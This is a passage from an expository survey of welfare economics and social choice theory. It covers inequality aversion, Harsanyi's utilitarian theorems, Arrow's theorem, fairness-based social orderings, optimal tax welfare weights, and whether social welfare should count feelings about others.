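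Rankings of bundles do not provide this information. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, discussed in the next section, shows how little can be done with rankings alone.

Adding also allows many small gains to outweigh one large loss. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man called Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, but under a sum of square roots a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. Under leximin we would rescue Jones, but millions of people would also have to accept large losses to help the worst-off person slightly.

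*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2023) proves that it is hard to find a rule between these extremes. Suppose we accept that any number of rich people should each give up 1 to raise a poor person by 10, and that one person should give up 1 if three others each gain 5. In a society of 10 poor people and 330 rich ones, we first help the poor one at a time, so each of them gains 10 and each rich person loses 10. Then each poor person gives up 1 eleven times, and each time three different rich people gain 5. We approved every step, but each poor person ends up 1 worse off and each rich person 5 worse off. Sakamoto avoids the contradiction by letting the gains of the many prevail only if the gainers make up a large enough *share* of the population, and three people out of 340 might not be enough.

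The right amount of inequality aversion may also depend on how well off the society is. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) is motivated by triage. Hospitals normally favour the sickest patients, but in a crisis they try to save the most lives. The simplest rule in the paper gives the worst-off person a weight equal to society's welfare level, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average person the remaining weight. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 40 and 60 per cent, and the only ventilator would multiply either patient's chance by 1.5. Giving it to the weaker patient produces a welfare level of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for giving it to the stronger one. If the chances were 10 and 15 per cent, the levels would be 0.150 and 0.153, so the stronger patient would get it.

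### Asking the public

Governments increasingly judge policies by life satisfaction, which people report on a scale from 0 to 10, and usually count every one-point gain equally. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked a representative sample of 2,068 people in the UK how much each gain should count. They set the importance of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents rated the higher steps from 0 to 100.

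| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The median ε was 0.48, close to the 0.5 that corresponds to summing square roots. With these weights, raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3 is worth more (100,000) than raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9 (75,000). But 0.48 is too low to favour equality in the example above. If we halve the levels to fit the scale, (2, 10) is still better than (5, 5).

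Twenty-one per cent of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. Their ε was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who found the questions completely clear, so Layard and Oparina suspect that 0.48 is too low. Happier people were less averse to inequality, with an ε of 0.14 among those who rated their own lives at 10 and 0.57 among those at 3 or 4. People in higher-income households were slightly more averse to it.

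A deeper problem is that respondents applied their own understanding of the scale. Someone who thinks that going from 2 to 3 improves a life more than going from 9 to 10 would give the same answers as someone who cares about inequality, even if they don't care about it themselves. Layard and Oparina assume that the steps are equal and cite evidence for this assumption, but the survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

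The method matters even more. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, had 300 UK adults choose between certain and risky outcomes, some for themselves and some for society. Their answers gave raising someone's life satisfaction from 8 to 10 between 2% and 13% of the weight of raising it from 2 to 4, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. The figure in Layard and Oparina's data was more than 50%. Method also matters in studies of income, where ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers from a richer person to a poorer one, but between 1 and over 3 when they choose between whole societies. A government that wants to use the public's own weights would first have to choose which question to ask.

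### Harsanyi's impartial observer

John Harsanyi tried to derive the utilitarian rule from the principles about risk in expected utility theory, which most economists already accepted. This theory measures a person's utility through gambles. Suppose Ann's utility is 0 with no bread and 1 with 12 loaves. If she thinks 6 loaves for certain are as good as a 70 per cent chance of 12 loaves and a 30 per cent chance of none, her utility from 6 loaves is 0.7. Her utility from any gamble is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

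Harsanyi published the impartial-observer argument in 1953. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out its premises.

1. One situation is morally better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it when they had an equal chance of being anyone in it.
2. The observer's preferences follow expected utility theory.
3. When the observer imagines being Bob, they take on Bob's tastes and rank gambles as he does.

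The observer's utility is then the average of everybody's utilities. For a fixed number of people, the average ranks situations the same way as the sum. If the numbers in the example are utilities, the observer chooses (4, 20), which has an average of 12, over the alternative, which has an average of 10.

John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, but he denied that they should treat every place as equally likely. He thought they would give priority to the worst-off, whom he identified by their rights, opportunities and income rather than their utility. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that judging options by their worst possible result leads to absurd decisions, such as refusing to cross a road to collect a fortune.

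Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already distinguished the maximin rule for risky choices from his principle of fairness, and wrote that his reasons for the principle did not depend on the rule. So the absurd decisions that the rule leads to do not refute the principle, but Rawls needs some other reason for giving the worst-off absolute priority. One reason he gave is that people must be able to keep to their agreement even if they end up worst off.

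### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does without the observer. It has three premises.

1. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking of gambles does too.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good for society, and it is better for society if somebody also finds it better.

It follows that society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an intuitive proof, which we can simplify. Suppose Ann and Bob could each win a prize, and compare two ways of using a coin. In the joint toss, both win on heads and neither wins on tails. In the opposed toss, only Ann wins on heads and only Bob wins on tails. Each of them has a 50 per cent chance in both tosses, so both are indifferent, and by the third premise society is too. By the second premise, we can write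 this as

½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(Ann only) + ½W(Bob only),

where W is the social value of an outcome. If we set W(neither) at 0, the value of both winning is the value of Ann winning plus the value of Bob winning. When only Ann is affected, society must rank gambles as she does, so the value of her winning is her own utility multiplied by some weight. The same goes for Bob. The weights are equal if we can compare people's well-being and think it doesn't matter who has which level.

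The theorem assumes that people agree about the probabilities. When they disagree, the premises generally contradict one another.

### Are these utilities welfare?

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. The utilities describe how people choose between gambles, whereas a utilitarian wants to add up how well their lives go. Suppose everyone's utility is the logarithm of their well-being, because people are cautious about risks to it. Society should then add the logarithms, which is a form of prioritarianism and ranks well-being levels of (10, 10) above (4, 20) even though the second total is larger. Sen therefore wrote in 1986 that Harsanyi's observer theorem was about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense". John Weymark added that the sum is partly a convention. We could cube Ann's utilities and adjust the formula for evaluating gambles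 so that her ranking stayed the same, but society's value would no longer be a weighted sum of these numbers.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with a utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. They prove that if this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, then each person's welfare numbers must match the utilities that represent their preferences over gambles, apart from the choice of unit and zero. To see why, suppose everyone's gamble utility were the square root of their welfare. The utilitarian thinks the two-person welfare levels (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good, since each adds up to 2. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian must also rank them by a weighted sum of square roots. With weights of 1, these sums are 2, 1.41 and 1.41, and no other positive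 weights make all three equal.

This answers Sen only if utilitarians must respect people's choices about gambles. A utilitarian could reject that requirement, for example because cautious people turn down gambles that would on average give them better lives. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen's criticism, not to have proved utilitarianism.

The missing step is Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is better for someone than another exactly when it gives them more well-being on average. It implies that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing it all is just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. John Broome suggests that we may have no prior idea of what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, and that we could use gambles to define it. The hypothesis would then be true by definition, but a critic could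 define the size of gains differently and reach a different rule.

Whatever we call the numbers, the theorem implies that if everyone has the same attitude to risks to their well-being, society must be exactly as averse to inequality as each person is to risk. But most participants in Cooper and colleagues' survey were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives.

In *Linking Social and Personal Preferences*, Zame, Tungodden and colleagues (2026) study a weaker connection within one person. They identify when we can predict someone's risky choices for themselves and others from their choices about personal risk and about sharing without risk. Suppose Ann thinks $10 each is exactly as good as $14 for herself and nothing for Bob. If she remains indifferent when one replaces the other in any gamble, we can translate gambles that affect Bob into gambles over her own money,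 then predict her choices from her attitude to personal risk. In their experiment, participants made all three kinds of choice, and a large majority chose consistently with the theory once the researchers allowed for mistakes.

People may not take the same risks for others as for themselves. In Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), *I Choose For You*, participants who bore a cost when choosing for somebody else were on average more risk-averse than when choosing for themselves. A planner may therefore select different policies depending on whether they follow the choices people make for themselves or the choices people make for others.

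### One kidney and two patients

Peter Diamond objected to the theorem's second premise in 1967. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, need a kidney equally and only one is available. Giving it to Ann produces utilities of (1, 0) and giving it to Bob produces (0, 1). Many people think tossing a coin would be fairer.

A planner who maximises expected social welfare cannot prefer the coin toss to choosing one of the outcomes directly. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same social value, *v*, the toss is worth ½*v* + ½*v* = *v*. This is true of any social welfare function, however much it favours equality, because the planner values the toss only for the outcomes it may lead to.

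A defender of expected utility can treat losing a fair toss and being passed over as different outcomes, like "$6 won" and "$6 earned" in the spectator experiments. The (1, 0) that follows a toss may then be better than the (1, 0) that follows an official's decision. The distinction seems reasonable, but it can require giving up welfarism, the view that only well-being levels matter. If Bob never learns how the official chose, being passed over may make his life no worse than losing a toss would, and the planner then has to count the unfairness separately from anyone's well-being.

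Broome made the problem harder by adding a toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Ann and Bob have the same chances as in Diamond's toss, but neither can end up better off than the other. Intuitively, this joint toss seems best, Diamond's opposed toss second, and choosing one patient outright worst. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem uses the same joint and opposed tosses, so anyone who thinks the joint toss is better rejects the step in which society is indifferent between them.

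Equality can enter the calculation in two simple ways. An ex ante egalitarian works out each person's average prospects and then judges how equal those prospects are. An ex post egalitarian judges how equal each possible outcome is and then takes the average. To compare them, suppose both value any pair of levels at their total minus half the gap between them.

| Prospect | Ex ante | Ex post | Average of the two |
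|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposed toss: (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Joint toss: (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ex ante planner recognises that a toss is fairer than a decree but ranks the two tosses equally. The ex post planner distinguishes between the tosses but considers Diamond's no better than a decree. Utilitarians, and prioritarians who judge outcomes, rank all four prospects equally.

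Averaging the two calculations produces the intuitive order, but it violates more than one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the joint toss led to (0.9, 0.9) or (0, 0). Ann and Bob would both prefer the opposed toss, because each would expect 0.5 from it and only 0.45 from the joint toss. The averaging planner would still choose the joint toss, at 0.9 against 0.75. The ex ante planner never overrules a preference that everyone shares. But once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the situation is (1, 0) again, and by the same calculation another toss would be better. To stop, the planner has to count the chance that Bob has already had.

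The intuition about the joint toss is also weaker than Diamond's. If 1 means living and 0 means dying, many people would rather save one patient for certain than risk losing both. Fleurbaey concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that defining social welfare under uncertainty is "still a matter of bafflement".

### Experiments on sharing chances

Economists have tested whether people want to share chances. In a probabilistic dictator game, Ann decides how likely she is to win a prize that would otherwise go to Bob. Le Lec's 2019 thesis, *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*, reprints a 2010 paper on an early version of the game, which he ran with Michal Krawczyk. In that experiment and a later one by other researchers, at least a third of participants gave the other person some chance of winning.

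If Ann prefers winning to Bob winning, expected utility theory implies that she should keep the entire chance of winning for herself, even if she is somewhat altruistic. The expected utility of any lottery between the two outcomes is a weighted average of their utilities, so it cannot exceed the utility of the outcome she prefers. In Feldman and López Vargas (2023), *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, each participant made 28 decisions about sharing chances, and between 50 and 60 per cent consistently shared them in a fairness-seeking way.

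Feldman and López Vargas point out that Zame and colleagues' theory cannot explain this because it assumes state monotonicity, which means that if one option is at least as good as another however the coin lands, it is at least as good overall. Ann likes winning at least as much as whatever the toss would give her, so she should not toss. The large majority whose choices fitted that theory did different tasks from the participants who shared chances, so both findings may be right.

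Participants also cared about how unequal the outcomes were. Some gambles paid both people the same amount, while others paid one person the high amount and the other the low one. The decision-maker's own risk was identical, but participants chose the safe option over 50 per cent more often when the gamble paid the two people different amounts. So both kinds of egalitarian concern appear in people's choices, as in the last column of the table. An existing model combines them in much the same way, using Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. It predicts that people who care more about equal chances will also take more risks, but Feldman and López Vargas found no evidence of this.

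Seven and Peeters (2026), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, show that a concern for equal chances is compatible with expected utility if the person's selfish preferences depart from expected utility in a way that offsets that concern. The two still conflict if people must also follow expected utility when nobody else is involved.

These experiments may not show that people think a toss is fairer. Participants may have shared chances for the same reason Norma shares money, to avoid being responsible for the other person's loss. They were also dividing chances they could have kept, whereas the official with the kidney has nothing to gain.

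## Ranking allocations without comparing utilities

The social welfare functions in the previous section need well-being numbers that can be compared between people, and there is no agreed way to produce them. A government would like a rule that ranks every allocation but, like the envy test, uses only people's own rankings. For decades, most economists thought that Kenneth Arrow had proved such a rule impossible.

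### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a social ranking. If there are at least two people and three options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

1. The social ranking is complete and transitive, whatever preferences people have.
2. If everyone prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
3. Society's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
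4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose Ann ranks three budgets in the order X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cara ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the social ranking is circular.

The theorem depends on a wide range of possible preferences. If the budgets differ only in size, and everyone prefers sizes closer to their own favourite, majority voting is consistent. The range is also limited when people divide goods, because they always want more. Paul Samuelson once claimed that the theorem had no bearing on this problem, but economists have since proved versions of the theorem for dividing goods among people who care only about their own bundles.

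### What a fairness judgement needs to know

Economists who work on fairness reject Arrow's third condition. Suppose Jones has 8 apples and 4 loaves, Smith has 4 apples and 8 loaves, and we are considering whether Jones should give Smith an apple and a loaf. If both lean towards apples, as Ann does, both think Jones has the better bundle, which is a reason for him to give. If both lean towards bread, as Bob does, both think Smith already has the better bundle. But the third condition requires the same verdict in both cases, because in each Jones is against the transfer and Smith is in favour.

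To tell the cases apart, we have to know what Jones and Smith think of each other's bundles, which means considering a further allocation in which they have swapped. The envy test uses the same information. Fleurbaey and Maniquet avoid the name "irrelevant alternatives" because it is controversial whether these alternatives are irrelevant.

Fair allocations exist, but social rankings that meet Arrow's conditions do not. Some economists thought this was because selecting good allocations is easier than ranking all of them. Fleurbaey replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a selection is already a ranking with two grades. He thinks the results differ because fairness tests use more information about preferences than Arrow's conditions allow.

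One way to add information is to allow comparisons of utility, as Amartya Sen did, which leads back to social welfare functions. Another, proposed by Bengt Hansson in 1973 and Elisha Pazner in 1979, is to use more of each person's own ranking. An indifference curve is the set of all bundles that a person finds as good as a given one. On their proposal, the social ranking of two allocations may depend on the whole indifference curve through each person's bundle in each allocation. If people's tastes change but those curves stay the same, the social ranking must stay the same. This requirement is weaker than Arrow's condition, and some rules satisfy it along with all his other conditions.

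### Building a social ordering function

A social ordering function takes people's preferences and the total resources and returns a complete ranking of all allocations. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's leading example turns egalitarian-equivalence into such a function. For each person, it finds the share of total resources that they would consider as good as their bundle. It then ranks allocations by leximin, which compares the smallest shares first.

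In the apples-and-bread economy, Ann likes (8, 4) as much as a bundle of about 6.35 apples and 6.35 loaves, which is 53 per cent of the 12 apples and 12 loaves available. The table ranks three allocations from best to worst.

| Ann has | Bob has | Ann's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) | (4, 8) | 53% | 53% |
| (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 50% | 50% |
| (4, 1⅓) | (8, 10⅔) | 23% | 81% |

The Pareto principle ranks the first allocation above the second but cannot rank the second against the third. The rule ranks the equal split above the third allocation, even though the third is efficient and the equal split is not.

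The percentages look like utilities, but they depend only on indifference curves, which stay the same if we cube Ann's utility function.

A ranking is most useful when the best allocation cannot be achieved. Suppose Ann and Bob start from the equal split and the law fixes the price of an apple at one and a half loaves. Under the rule, Ann would buy two-thirds of an apple for one loaf, which gives her a share of 50.5 per cent and Bob 53.3 per cent. Any larger or smaller trade would leave Ann worse off. The result is inefficient, but a test that accepted only efficient allocations would require the only efficient trade at this price, about 1.6 apples for 2.4 loaves, which would leave Ann worse off than the equal split.

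In the review *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Adler praises the construction but finds it puzzling that the ranking depends on total resources. Suppose twelve more apples sit in a warehouse that nobody can open. Counting them brings the total to 24 apples and 12 loaves, and the allocation in the first row then gives Ann a share of 33 per cent and Bob 42 per cent. Giving Ann (9, 4) and Bob (3, 8) would produce shares of 36 and 38 per cent, so this allocation now ranks above the first, although it ranked below it before. Adler thinks a planner should decide which allocations are better before asking which are possible. Fleurbaey and Maniquet answer that a ranking that ignores total resources and respects the Pareto principle may fail to choose the equal split even when it is efficient. Adler replies that this may not be a fault, because people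 with different tastes may not be equally well off with equal bundles.

### Why a simple transfer principle fails

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, proved that a principle for ranking allocations without comparing utilities contradicts the Pareto principle as soon as two people have different tastes. The principle, which seems obvious, is that if one person has more of every good than another, a transfer from the first to the second is no loss to society, as long as the receiver does not end up with more than the giver. An example with two people, Ann and Bob, shows the contradiction.

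| Allocation | Ann has | Bob has | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (12, 6) | (14, 10) | 9.52 | 11.19 |
| X | (13, 8) | (13, 8) | 11.06 | 9.41 |
| Y | (10, 14) | (6, 12) | 11.19 | 9.52 |
| Z | (8, 13) | (8, 13) | 9.41 | 11.06 |

In W, Bob has more of both goods. If he gives Ann an apple and two loaves, we reach X, so X is at least as good as W. In Y, Ann has more of both, and a transfer to Bob leads to Z, so Z is at least as good as Y. But both people prefer W to Z, so W is better than Z, and both prefer Y to X, so Y is better than X. These four rankings form a cycle, so X would have to be better than itself.

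These allocations use different totals of apples and bread. With a fixed total, the contradiction does not arise for two people, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that it does for three or more.

Anyone who keeps the Pareto principle must therefore accept that a person with less of everything is sometimes better off. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012), in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice*, explain why this can be reasonable when the goods are income and health. Suppose Ann has $3,000 a month and a bad back, and would be just as happy with $2,000 and perfect health. Bob has $2,500 and an equally bad back, and would be just as happy with $2,400 and perfect health. Ann can fairly say that she is worse off than Bob, because the bad back matters more to her. If both were healthy, she could not say this. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert therefore approve transfers from richer to poorer only between people who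 have the same preferences or who are both in perfect health.

The $2,000 and the $2,400 are called healthy-equivalent incomes. The method can also handle inconsistent answers. If Ann's answer ranges from $1,900 to $2,100 depending on how we ask, those are her low and high estimates. One allocation is then definitely better than another if its smallest low estimate is above the other's smallest high estimate.

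### From mild transfers to absolute priority

Even the restricted transfer principle has a drastic consequence. Suppose Ann and Amy have the same tastes, and Ann has (9, 9) while Amy has (2, 2). We approve of transfers in which nothing is lost and Amy still has less than Ann afterwards. Moving to (6, 6) for Ann and (2.1, 2.1) for Amy would take 3 of each good from Ann to give Amy 0.1 of each, and nothing we have said so far seems to justify that.

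Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that we must accept it if we also accept Hansson's independence condition and the principle that two allocations are equally good when everyone is indifferent between them. A simplified version of the reasoning follows.

1. Imagine that Ann and Amy had different tastes from their real ones, though still the same as each other's. The indifference curves through (9, 9), (6, 6), (2.1, 2.1) and (2, 2) are unchanged, but one curve in between now passes through both (8.95, 8.95) and (3.05, 24.05). Ann's real tastes strongly favour the first of these bundles, but someone could consistently have the imagined tastes.
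2. Ann gives Amy 0.05 of each good. Ann now has (8.95, 8.95) and Amy has (2.05, 2.05).
3. Replace Ann's bundle with (3.05, 24.05). With the imagined tastes she is indifferent, so this is no better or worse for society.
4. Ann gives Amy another 0.05 of each good. Ann now has (3, 24) and Amy has (2.1, 2.1).
5. Ann finds (3, 24) exactly as good as (6, 6), so replace one with the other.

No step made things worse, so the final allocation is at least as good as the first under the imagined tastes. These differ from Ann and Amy's real tastes only in indifference curves that pass through neither allocation, so the independence condition implies the same ranking under the real tastes.

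The same argument works for transfers as small as we like, so the change is acceptable however little Amy gains and however much Ann loses, as long as Ann stays ahead. This gives absolute priority to the worse-off of two people with the same tastes. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert use their rule for comparing people in perfect health to extend this priority to people with different tastes, so that the allocation with the higher minimum healthy-equivalent income is always better.

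The result could be a surprising truth about justice, or one of the premises could be wrong. The independence condition is the obvious one to doubt, because the crucial curve in step 1 is not anyone's actual indifference curve. Adler argues that if we could measure well-being on a common scale, the distance between two of Ann's indifference curves might well depend on the rest of her preferences. There would then be no reason to ignore the curves in between.

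Absolute priority also follows without the independence condition. Fleurbaey and Maniquet replace that condition with a requirement that people unaffected by a change play no part in judging it. They also extend the transfer principle to any two people when the receiver's indifference curve after the transfer lies entirely below the giver's. Adler admits that the new condition is harder to dispute.

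The theorems are best understood as results about information. To say that Ann's loss of 3 outweighs Amy's gain of 0.1, we need a rate at which losses to one person offset gains to another, and a ranking of bundles does not provide one. Leximin does not need such a rate. Someone who finds the sacrifice absurd therefore has a good reason to look for a measure of well-being that is comparable across people, though Adler concedes that none is generally accepted. Someone who rejects all such measures is left with absolute priority, whether or not they find it attractive.

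Fleurbaey and Maniquet stress that absolute priority is less radical than it sounds, because much depends on who counts as worst off. In the table of three allocations, the worst-off person was the one with the smallest share of total resources. They write that even free-market libertarians could find a version that suits them.

### Fair income taxes

The choice of who counts as worst off greatly affects taxation. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2005), in *Fair social orderings when agents have unequal production skills*, ranked allocations among people who differ in skills and tastes for work. Their rankings favor compensating people for low skill and giving everyone equal access to resources whatever their tastes. In 2006 they applied the approach to income tax, adding the principle that the government should not redistribute if everyone is equally skilled.

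The 2006 version measures a worker's situation by the untaxed hourly wage at which the worker, free to choose their hours, would be exactly as well off as they are now. If taxes take a tenth of the income of a lowest-skilled worker who insists on working the same hours whatever the pay, this wage is 10 per cent below the actual one. The government cannot see people's tastes, so there could be such a worker at any income within reach of the least skilled. The worst-off person is then whoever pays the highest average tax rate in that range, and the best tax system makes this rate as low as possible.

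Suppose the least skilled can earn at most $20,000 by working full time. One scheme pays $10,000 to people with no earnings and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned. Another pays $6,000 and withdraws 10 cents. At $20,000, the first scheme pays nothing and the second still pays $4,000, an average tax rate of minus 20 per cent. The second scheme is better by this criterion, although it pays $4,000 less to people with no earnings. In general, the largest subsidies under the criterion go to low-skilled people who work long hours. That result is hard to defend when people work short hours because they are ill or cannot find more work, since their hours are treated as a matter of taste.

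### Welfare weights and the Pareto principle

Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, express views about fairness more directly. They give each person a weight equal to the value society puts on an extra dollar for that person. A small tax reform that leaves total revenue unchanged is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. The weights can depend on need or desert and do not have to reflect anyone's utility. For example, people who would work if there were no benefits could get a low weight, and people below the poverty line could get a high one.

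The weights fit into existing formulas, such as the one for the best flat tax rate, (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *e*). Here *e* measures how strongly total income responds to the share that people keep after tax, and *g* is the weighted average income divided by the ordinary average. Suppose that under this tax half the population earns $20,000 and half earns $80,000. Society wants to help people from poor backgrounds, who make up 60 per cent of the low earners and 20 per cent of the high earners, so low earners get three times the weight of high earners. The weighted average income is $35,000 and the ordinary average is $50,000, so *g* is 0.7. If *e* is 0.25, the best tax rate is about 55 per cent. If people from poor backgrounds were equally common in both groups, *g* would be 1 and the best rate would be zero.

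The objection is that counting anything besides well-being seems to conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose everyone is equally well off under two tax systems, but one is fairer. If fairness counts in its own right, society must prefer the fairer system even though nobody does. Sen used this argument against the Pareto principle, while Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, use a similar one against fairness. The section on ethical theory discusses their argument.

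Saez and Stantcheva reply that as long as no weight is negative, their method never selects a tax system that a small reform could improve for everyone. They admit that it compares only neighbouring tax systems and cannot rank two distant ones. They expect this to matter little, since most applications have only one candidate for the optimum.

Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, shows that the limitation is more serious. He considers libertarian weights, which are higher for people who have paid more tax. Suppose a worker considers the effort of earning $100,000 as bad as losing $50,000. A flat tax of $50,000 then leaves the worker with no net gain from working. Under a 100 per cent tax, the worker earns nothing and pays nothing. The worker is indifferent between the two taxes, but pays $50,000 under the first and nothing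 under the second. We can turn this into a cycle with three groups of workers, in the east, the west and the interior.

1. The east pays the flat $50,000, the interior faces the 100 per cent tax and pays nothing, and the west pays a flat $25,000. The east pays more than the west, so moving a little tax from east to west is an improvement.
2. Gradually exchange the tax systems of the east and the interior, while keeping the east's small gain. Nobody becomes better or worse off along the way and revenue stays the same, so the weights register no change.
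3. The west now pays more than the east, so moving the little bit of tax back is an improvement.
4. Exchange the two systems back again, which also changes nothing for anyone.

We have returned to the starting point after two improvements and no losses, so by this method the original tax system is better than itself. Sher proves that weights avoid such cycles only if they come from adding up individual utilities, possibly after transforming each person's utility. Economists could already use weights of that kind before Saez and Stantcheva's method. He also shows that the cycles can occur among tax systems that are very close together, so limiting the method to small changes does not solve the problem.

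A defender of the weights could still use them to judge a single reform, as one consideration among several. But a government that followed them repeatedly could approve each reform in a series and end up where it started.

There are two consistent ways to keep fairness in the theory. Fleurbaey and Maniquet keep the Pareto principle and use fairness to decide how to compare people, for instance by counting low skill, but not a taste for leisure, as a disadvantage. This approach cannot satisfy a libertarian who thinks high taxes are wrong in themselves, because it must rank two tax systems equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Sher would let such a libertarian give up the Pareto principle and accept a tax system that everyone likes slightly less if it better respects people's rights.

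## Whether social welfare should count feelings about other people

The libertarian in the previous section thought one of two tax systems was wrong, although everyone was equally well off under both, so he had to give up the Pareto principle. If his dislike of that system counted toward his own welfare, he would be worse off under it and the conflict would disappear. Most welfare economists do not count such feelings, because they think people's shares should not depend on who happens to be kind or spiteful. Critics reply that a planner who leaves these feelings out overrules people's actual preferences.

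### A sadist, a mother and a citizen

Suppose ten sadists would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a beating that lowers Bob's utility by 8. The beating raises total utility only if their pleasure counts.

Feelings about other people can also be kind, as when a mother gives bread to her grown son. They start with 9 loaves each, and each person's well-being from their own bread is the square root of the number of loaves they have. The mother cares 1.5 times as much about her son's well-being as about her own. If she gives him 5 loaves, her own well-being falls from 3 to 2 and his rises from 3 to about 3.74. Her utility, which includes her concern for him, rises from 7.5 to about 7.61, so both of them prefer the gift.

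The two rich people in the section on markets are examples of citizens who want less inequality. Incomes there were 100, 100 and 10, and everyone had strong Fehr–Schmidt preferences. Each rich person would gladly pay a tax of 1 to the poor person if the other paid too.

The table gives the change in total utility, depending on which feelings we count.

| | Counting no feelings | Counting every feeling | Leaving out malice and envy |
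|---|---|---|---|
| The beating | −8 | +2 | −8 |
| The mother's gift | −0.26 | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| The tax on both rich people | 0 | +4.8 | +2.4 |

A planner who counts no feelings protects Bob, but also treats the mother's gift as a loss, even though both people want it. A planner who counts every feeling approves of both the gift and the beating. The last column probably comes closest to what most people would say, but it requires the planner to sort feelings into good and bad. In the last row, half the gain disappears because the poor person's dislike of being behind no longer counts. Someone with 10 may have good reason to resent neighbours with 100, and it is odd to count the pity of the rich but not the resentment of the poor.

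Giving priority to the worst-off does not reliably protect Bob either. Suppose a lonely sadist has a well-being of 1 and Bob has 10. If hurting Bob would raise the sadist to 2 and lower Bob to 2.5, then hurting him is an improvement under leximin, because the lowest level of well-being rises from 1 to 2.

### Malice and external preferences

Harsanyi, a preference utilitarian, wanted to count the mother's feelings but not the sadists'. He argued in 1977 that our duty to help people get what they want comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require us to help them hurt another. On this view, a sadist still has a full claim to food, work and everything else he wants for himself, but no one has a duty to satisfy his malice.

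The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" in 1986. He contrasted it with rights, which leave people's preferences as they are and rule out certain results. A right against assault would protect Bob from any number of sadists, but their pleasure would still count in decisions where he has no right at stake, such as whether the council spends its last money on a handrail for his steps or on a flower bed.

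Ronald Dworkin, whose auction appeared in an earlier section, drew the line elsewhere. He distinguished personal preferences, about what one will have or do oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should have or do. He thought utilitarians should leave out kindly external preferences as well as hostile ones. One of his examples is a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 citizens would use the pool, 45 would use the theatre, and 15 would use neither but admire athletes. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 45 to 40. If the admirers' preferences count too, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin objects that the swimmers then benefit from other people's regard for them as well as from their own wish to swim.

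The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that including the admirers' preferences does not count anyone twice. Each of the 100 citizens has one preference, and ignoring the admirers would leave out 15 people. Hart seems right if the town is holding a vote. If the town is measuring how much better off each option would make people, Dworkin has the better case, because an admirer who never uses the pool gains little from it.

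### When double counting is a mistake

The economist Paul Milgrom raised a related objection in 1993, in a debate about surveys that ask people how much they would pay for a public project. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 8 to a son. His mother gains or loses half as much as he does, so she says it is worth 4 to her. Their answers add up to 12, more than the cost, so the project seems worthwhile.

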